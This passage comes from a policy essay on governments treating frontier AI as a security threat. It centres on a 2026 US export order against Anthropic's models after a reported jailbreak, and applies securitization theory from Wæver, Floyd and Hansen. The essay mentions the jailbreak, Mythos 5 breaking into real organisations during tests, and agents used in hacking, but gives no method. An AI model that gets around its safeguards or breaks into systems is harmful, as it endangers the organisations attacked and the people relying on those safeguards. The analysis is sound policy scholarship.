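As with the June order, political leaders made the decision, and here they were also the customer in a contract dispute. But this time Anthropic had a real way to appeal. The lawsuits also made public that the government's case depended on restrictions Anthropic had openly built into its product, not on any act of espionage. The process was slow, though. Seven months after the designation, the company had won one case and lost the other, and it was still shut out of defence work.

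### What can outsiders check?

After the June letter, Anthropic had to guess which report the officials were relying on. Once it had the Amazon report, it could try the same requests on other models and publish the results. Outsiders need at least that much information to tell whether officials have made a mistake.

Classified criteria make this kind of check impossible. Suppose the NSA has set its threshold for a covered frontier model too low, so that officials hold back fairly harmless models. An academic would normally discover this by applying the test to models whose abilities are well known. If the threshold is secret, she cannot, and a company stuck in a review cannot show that officials treated a rival's similar model more leniently. Leicht adds that officials can dismiss experts who disagree by saying that the experts have not seen what the secret systems can do.

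Governments can examine models without keeping the rules secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the American arrangement with the European Union's. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models, but it does so under published articles of the AI Act. RUSI also asks whether the 30 days of early access in Trump's executive order are the minimum a proper review needs or just the period negotiators could agree on, a question nobody outside the process can answer.

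Private letters cause a similar difficulty for other companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticizes the letters for leaving industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat. A rival developer could not tell from Lutnick's letter whether its own model had the same fault or how to avoid the same treatment. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

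Some secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak, like an unpatched flaw in ordinary software, is useful to criminals until the developer blocks it. But officials can explain how they judge severity without publishing the jailbreak. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. The industry wrote this scale for itself, so it is hardly neutral, but it shows that a government could publish one without helping attackers.

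### Can caution look disloyal?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that legislators can usually compromise on a proposed safety rule, but not once politicians have tied national survival to staying ahead of China. Anyone who wants to slow an American company then seems to be helping the enemy, and leniency becomes the only patriotic choice. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

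Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on three false assumptions:

- Deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months.
- Rules slow innovation down. He replies that clear rules often help companies, because they remove uncertainty about what the law will require and who will be liable.
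- Winning the race makes the country safer. He replies that without safeguards, the same race puts tools for disinformation and biological weapons into the hands of adversaries.

The first reply can be challenged. Two models with similar test scores can still differ in military value, and someone who expects AI to speed up its own development may think even a lead of a few months is decisive. The other two replies don't depend on how long a lead lasts.

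It is also unclear how much talk of an AI race has achieved by itself. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended with warnings about China, but the ban never became law. Companies that dislike regulation for commercial reasons would have opposed it whatever China did. And Lutnick cited national security to restrict an American company more severely than any state law had. Security framing can evidently be used for or against regulation, depending on what those in power see as the threat.

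The designation of Anthropic comes closer to a test of loyalty. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the idea of an arms race also lowers safety thresholds. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Even during the Cold War, he held that experts in a democracy should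 measure risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which ones are acceptable.

Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own, citing the supposed race and speculative existential risks to justify the rapid military use of unreliable systems. They think this could weaken the United States by letting adversaries exploit the systems' faults.

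The claim that the threshold for acceptable risk has fallen is most convincing for the armed forces, which have long had written standards for it. If commanders adopt an AI system that would fail those standards, they have clearly lowered the threshold. The claim is harder to support for civilian frontier models, because there was no agreed threshold to begin with.

Starr's principle also makes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic look less one-sided. The company restricted its model partly out of concern for safety, and officials treated the restrictions as a defect, as Khlaaf and Myers West would predict. But Starr's view implies that Congress should decide what risks the armed forces may take, rather than officials or a company's engineers.

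### What drops off the agenda?

Many critics fear that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this fear in preregistered headline experiments in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophe remained just as worried about immediate harms, though their concern should have fallen if worry were a fixed quantity.

The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. But the participants read only a few headlines, and the result may not hold for someone who hears about extinction every week for a year.

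Surveys of public concern also reveal little about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but an official who spends a day testing a model for hacking skills cannot spend the same day testing it for discrimination. Ministers divide up staff and money, and they need not follow the public's priorities. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, ministers said that it would not focus on bias, a change that such surveys could not have detected. Whether the public lost anything depends on whether another regulator took up the work.

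Security framing can narrow attention within security too. RUSI worries that governments are concentrating on the newest models and neglecting basic protection, such as proper login checks, training against fraudulent emails and closer scrutiny of software suppliers. It cites a late 2025 attack on about thirty targets, most of which a Chinese state-sponsored group had automated. The group used a model already on sale, with software it had built around the model, so a review of unreleased models would not have stopped the attack.

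### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI lists fragmentation as one of three kinds of effect that come from treating access to frontier models as a security matter. Fragmentation means that different gatekeepers apply different rules. Each company has its own levels of access, and some security researchers do not know what kind they have. A European code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and the American government has added a classified threshold. These differences make independent evaluation harder. But companies were already choosing who could access their models in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, so security framing has at most made an existing problem worse.

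Exclusion mainly affects other countries. In June, customers in Europe lost Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. RUSI expects affected governments to rely more on their own models or on open ones, which Washington cannot switch off. Many open models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on one, Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI also mentions a European package on technological sovereignty and a British consortium's plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both surely took longer to prepare than the few days between Lutnick's letter and RUSI's analysis, so his order did not cause them, though it gave their supporters a good argument. A lasting move by foreign customers away from American models would be better evidence of the order's effect.

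RUSI uses "capture" to mean nearly the reverse of its usual sense, in which an industry controls its regulator. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Anthropic made some large promises when it got its models back. It would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, lend technical staff for the tests, set aside computing for government research and share reports on threats before publishing them. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and may have been willing to do much of this anyway, but it made these promises just after the government had shut down its best products.

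### Did the forecasters bring it about?

Leicht argued in 2025 that people who predict the securitization of AI help to make it happen. In his account, well-known figures declare that security agencies will soon take charge, and researchers and campaigners who want to stay relevant then describe their own proposals in security terms. Money and staff follow, and the prediction comes true partly because so many people prepared for it.

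He also thought that many of those making the prediction had something to gain. Close ties with the government would protect leading developers from new competitors, and defence contractors would win decades-long contracts. He suspected that others only wanted a striking way to say that AI will be very important. Whatever their motives, people stopped asking whether securitization was a good idea and discussed only how to do it.

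Anthropic's experience fits this account well. The company had said publicly that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. A few days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay saying that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. As Rozenshtein notes, Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government blocked Anthropic's model without providing that protection.

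But the warnings may have been accurate without being self-fulfilling. If Mythos was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed, officials would probably have worried about it even without years of predictions. Lutnick's power also came from a 2018 law that was not written for AI models. Leicht's argument better explains why governments renamed their AI institutes and gave them security tasks before Mythos appeared.

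The department lifted its controls after 18 days, so he was partly wrong that securitization cannot be reversed. But Kessler told the House that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

### The danger behind the restrictions

Defenders of the June order can point out that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards. Within days of the launch, a credible partner told officials that someone could get around those safeguards. If the report had been as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for public rule-making could have let attackers use the model for months. It is also reasonable to keep the evidence private for a few days while engineers work on a fix. A few weeks later, Anthropic disclosed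 that Mythos 5 was among the models that had broken into real organisations during tests.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process. The order may also have done some good. Within three weeks Anthropic had blocked the technique and begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If Sacks was right that the company had earlier refused to fix the problem, it might not have acted without pressure.

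This defence cannot explain the rule about nationality. A jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow, yet Lutnick's order allowed Americans to use Fable 5 and barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped to fix the fault. The order reached American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, and for the same reason it cut off American security teams. Lutnick seems to have restricted foreigners because he was using export law, not because they posed a particular danger.

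The Pentagon also had good reason to worry that a supplier could decide which tasks a system will refuse to perform. But a customer who dislikes a product's restrictions can usually buy a different one, and the department could have chosen another AI company without calling Anthropic a security risk.

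## When is it right to treat AI as a security threat, and can that be undone?

Whether the June order against Anthropic was right depends partly on how dangerous the company's model was, which the Copenhagen approach can't determine. Scholars who use it study how a speaker persuades an audience that something is a threat, and they set aside whether the speaker is correct. People who fear a catastrophe from AI object that this leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the threat is real.

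Some critics of securitization share the objection. Ian Loader, a criminologist at Oxford, compares securitization research with research on moral panics, in which sociologists usually assume that the public has overreacted. In both fields, he says, scholars rarely explain how they know the response was out of proportion.

### Why Wæver sets the question aside

Wæver does not deny that some dangers are real, but according to Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), he holds that neither a danger's reality nor a universal rule can settle how people should handle it. Someone has to choose in a particular situation and take responsibility for the consequences. Wæver does not present his own theory as neutral, and he argues in *Politics, Security, Theory* (2011) that the way scholars build a theory can itself have political effects.

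Wæver prefers "less security, more politics", a view he formed while studying the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could call a protest or a foreign contact a threat to the state and then use any means to stop it. People who wanted change there had to avoid giving them that excuse. Wæver also points out that security and insecurity both involve a threat and differ only in whether anyone has a response to it. He would rather have no threat to respond to, so he doesn't treat more security as a goal.

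He allows exceptions to this preference. Hansen quotes him as saying that responsible people will occasionally have to securitize "in order to block the worst".

Wæver is right that facts alone don't decide whether to treat AI as a security threat. Two people can agree that a model writes dangerous malware and still disagree about whether the NSA or a civilian agency should test it. But Wæver offers little help to an official who has to decide whether this is one of the cases where he would consider that justified.

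### Floyd's conditions

Rita Floyd, a scholar of international security, thinks that only a real threat can justify breaking the normal rules. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when war is morally permissible. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, a summary written for a discussion of the book, lists five conditions for starting a securitization:

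1. Just reason: there is an objective existential threat, meaning a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy something or its essential character.
2. Just referent: the thing under threat is worth protecting. People always are. A political order qualifies only if it meets a minimum of its own people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Right intention: the securitizing actor sincerely means to protect what it says it is protecting.
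4. Proportionality: the expected good is greater than the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Chance of success: securitization has a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions apply once the measures begin. They should address only the threat in question, do as little harm as possible while still working, and respect certain human rights. Floyd uses "securitization" to mean the exceptional measures themselves, which most reasonable people would normally reject because of the harm they cause or risk. She does not require an audience's consent or a legitimate authority, so a company, like a government, could in principle meet her conditions.

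Floyd developed the theory further in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her 2024 book *The Duty to Secure*. She calls a threat "objective" if the available evidence supports it, because nobody can know all the facts in advance. She also includes threats that people cause through neglect, so a developer that ignored a foreseeable accident could create an existential threat without intending harm.

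The main addition is a duty to securitize. Meeting the five conditions only makes securitization permissible. It becomes a duty once someone has tried the plausible, less harmful options and they have failed. Floyd argues that trying an option gives better evidence than predicting its results and may also reduce the threat. She makes an exception when there is already enough evidence that the alternatives won't work, as when missiles are in the air and it is too late for diplomacy.

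### Compulsory tests before release

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Floyd counts new legislation as politicization if it is compatible with ordinary conduct. The law would then need no justification as a security measure, and its supporters could defend it as they would drug trials. They would not have to prove that AI threatens anyone's survival, which is the hardest claim to prove.

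On Floyd's account, ordinary politics also means leaving the matter to bodies other than the armed forces and the traditional security establishment. A compulsory test would therefore look much more like securitization if the NSA ran it under secret criteria and a president introduced it by emergency order, with no right of appeal.

Even the first condition would be hard to apply. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, so there is good evidence of danger, but much less evidence that the danger is existential. Floyd defines existential danger fairly broadly, including the loss of a country's democracy as well as mass death, but she gives no figure for "sufficiently likely". In the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, many put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or higher. One official might consider a one-in-ten chance more than enough, while another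 might reply that researchers' opinions are weak evidence of the danger itself.

The fifth condition would be harder for the order to meet. A public law could provide the same tests with less secrecy and a right of appeal, so the president would have to show that dangerous models were arriving faster than Congress could act. The United States has tried voluntary reviews but not a compulsory public scheme, so he would have no duty to issue the order unless waiting was clearly hopeless.

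Officials might also deny that Floyd's conditions apply to them. Loader observes in the symposium that people often deny securitizing an issue while they are doing it. Executive Order 14409 is a good example. Its text rules out mandatory licensing, but companies found the voluntary review hard to refuse.

### A government race to get there first

A state-run crash programme, like the one Aschenbrenner expected, would be much harder to justify. It would probably involve secrecy, enormous spending and control over private companies' work. The supposed threat is that a rival state will build very advanced AI first and use it to dominate or destroy others.

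Floyd judges whether a hostile state is a real threat by looking at its capabilities and intentions, and by comparing what it says with what it does. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) draws on research into the security dilemma to object that capabilities and intentions are both highly uncertain. AI makes the dilemma worse because a rival can train a medical model and a military one in the same data centre.

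The proportionality condition is stricter than supporters of a programme might expect. Only protection from the threat counts as a benefit, so they can't cite new medicines or economic growth in its favour. They also have to weigh the harm the programme risks, including an accident caused by haste.

Whether the programme is worthwhile can depend on a difference of three percentage points in one estimate, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the programme there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival uses AI to conquer the country and a 5 per cent chance that someone loses control of an AI system. Assume that these disasters are equally terrible and that only one of them can happen, so the total danger is 15 per cent. The programme cuts the chance of conquest to 4 per cent, but the hurry raises the chance of losing control. If that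 chance rises to 9 per cent, the total danger falls to 13 per cent and the programme seems worthwhile. If it rises to 12 per cent, the total danger rises to 16 per cent and the programme makes things worse.

Even a programme that reduced the total danger would have to be more likely to succeed than less harmful options, such as an agreement with the rival or stronger protection for model weights. Its supporters must provide evidence of this, so evenly balanced evidence would count against them under Floyd's conditions. Floyd's theory identifies what they would have to prove, but it cannot settle the technical dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics over whether a lead would make AI safer.

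### Who would act for humanity?

Humanity easily passes Floyd's test of what is worth protecting, and Sears wanted governments to make its survival an explicit aim of security policy. In a 2020 article he called this "existential security" and contrasted it with national security and with human security, which protects individuals. He argued that the logic of security stays the same whatever is under threat, so governments could treat threats to humanity with the urgency they reserve for threats to the state.

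Hobson and Corry doubt that security can be scaled up so neatly. Ideas about security developed around sovereign states, especially after the Second World War, and include a sovereign who decides when normal rules no longer apply. The world has no sovereign, so powerful states would probably decide in humanity's name. In the past, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilization often excluded those they called savages. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite". They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) as the most dramatic sign that such thinking can lead to global surveillance and to policing that acts before anyone has done harm.

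Appeals to humanity's survival can lead to sweeping proposals, as in Lewis-Jones's argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, he combines Sears's ideas with Floyd's and argues that governments treat largely symbolic threats to the state as existential while accepting a physical risk of annihilation for everyone. He concludes that a world government with sole control of nuclear force may be morally required, although he sees little prospect of global nuclear control and warns that any harmful side effects would also be global.

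Floyd's conditions give only limited protection against the abuse that Hobson and Corry fear. She thinks the second and third conditions rule out actors who securitize for their own benefit. But a sincere group can still be small and unaccountable, and Floyd does not ask who gave it authority. Amodei's September plan, for example, would begin with companies and democratic governments. It might protect people in Indonesia very well, but they would have no say in it. This is a good reason to limit the powers of anyone who acts for humanity and to give other countries a vote, but it does not make the danger any smaller.

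### Is risk management fast enough?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments manage AI's risks through conventional policy rather than routinely securitizing it. They expect such responses to last longer and make cooperation easier. A rival has less reason to fear safety margins and inspections than a secret programme aimed at defeating it.

Paul Roe, a specialist in securitization, uses burglary to illustrate three ways to deal with a threat. The police can arrest the burglars (elimination), homeowners can fit alarms (management), or the town can offer young people training and a route to a job (transformation). Roe thinks Floyd's theory covers only elimination. With AI, a government could ban a dangerous model, repair the software it might attack, or try to end the race that leads companies to release models too early. Repairing the software would also make it safer against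 later models, which a ban on one model would not do.

The main objection to risk management is that it is too slow. Roe himself associates securitization with "silence and speed" and ordinary politics with debate. In September, Amodei warned that governments had only six to twelve months, which a legislature could easily spend on a single bill.

But officials can act quickly without acting well. Lutnick took Anthropic's models off the market within hours using a rule about foreigners that had little to do with the jailbreak. Legislators could also debate a power to halt releases before it is needed, then let officials use it within a day, provided the officials publish their reasons and a court can review the decision soon after. Medicines agencies can already suspend a dangerous drug. Amodei's November proposals include a power to stop a model, but Congress has not enacted it. If a severe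 danger appears before it does, the objection about speed will be correct, and officials will need something like Floyd's conditions to decide how far to go.

Risk management also has a drawback. Hobson and Corry warn that when security is extended to everything that might one day cause harm, its measures can spread further than anyone originally wanted. Software will always have flaws, so measures against them have no obvious end point like the end of a war. Legislators could limit this by giving each new power an expiry date, so that officials have to justify renewing it.

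### Four ways to end a securitization

Floyd thinks officials must desecuritize an issue once they have dealt with the threat, or immediately if the securitization was unjust from the start. Hansen describes four forms that desecuritization can take.

In change through stabilisation, rivals stop treating some of their dealings as security matters while the larger conflict continues. The model is Cold War détente, the easing of tension between East and West. Western politicians such as Willy Brandt accepted the existing order in Eastern Europe for the time being, hoping that governments there would allow more change if they felt less threatened. The channel between the United States and China for AI incidents could work similarly if engineers come to treat accident reports as routine while the race goes on. Hansen worries that stabilisation favours those already in power. In AI, two leading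 countries could accept each other's position and leave everyone else out.

Replacement occurs when one threat leaves the security agenda and another takes its place. American officials might, for example, stop worrying about American models and concentrate on Chinese ones. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks replacement is unavoidable because political communities need enemies. Hansen is less sure, and cites Wæver's suggestion that European countries came to treat their own violent past as the danger, which gave them a reason to cooperate. Governments could likewise treat the AI break-ins of July 2026 as something never to repeat, without needing a foreign enemy.

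Rearticulation means finding a political solution to the original problem. Denmark and the German states fought over their border in the nineteenth century. A 1920 referendum and later policies for the minorities on each side made the border an ordinary issue, and eventually an almost uncontroversial one. For AI, the equivalent might be a law that lets officials stop a dangerous release but gives developers published rules and a fair appeal. Hansen adds that no such solution is final, because politicians can always revive an old conflict.

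Silencing removes an issue from discussion without solving it. Megan MacKenzie found that after Sierra Leone's civil war, aid organisations described female soldiers as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on programmes that helped male fighters return to civilian life. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, existential risk largely disappeared from the official agenda, although nobody had shown that the danger had gone. The Paris case fits the concept only loosely, because governments had never fully securitized that risk. Hansen warns that the concept loses its value if it covers everything that people do not call a security matter.

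### Did the June order really end?

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. Whether this was desecuritization depends on what else changed. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which an audience accepts a warning, usually tacitly, from full securitization, in which behaviour also changes. Lifting the controls reversed the change in behaviour, at least in this case, but officials continued to describe frontier models as a security problem.

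Under Floyd's rule on timing, officials were right to keep the controls until Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, if it was as serious as they believed. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, there was never an existential threat, and the controls should have ended at once.

Floyd also says that officials should ideally announce a desecuritization publicly and drop the security language along with the measures. Hansen sees a difficulty, because an official who says something is no longer a threat is still talking about threats. In Anthropic's case, the head of export controls reminded companies in July that his agency could act again.

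Her last requirement is restorative measures that make a new securitization less likely. The common scale for judging jailbreaks that Anthropic began to draft with other companies could help, because developers and officials would assess the next jailbreak in the same way. Anthropic's promises to cooperate more closely with officials may also prevent another clash. But they tie the company more closely to the government's security work, whereas desecuritization should move the issue back into ordinary politics.

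The dispute with the Pentagon continued after the June order, and in September a court let the department keep treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Secrecy also makes it harder to return to normal politics. Hansen points out that people cannot press for that return if officials withhold the information that would make them want it, and the American framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in mid-October.

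Lifting the controls therefore looks more like a pause than a desecuritization. Congress could change this by requiring officials who restrict an AI model to publish their reasons, set an end date and allow an appeal. Without such a law, the commerce secretary can respond to the next serious jailbreak with another private letter.
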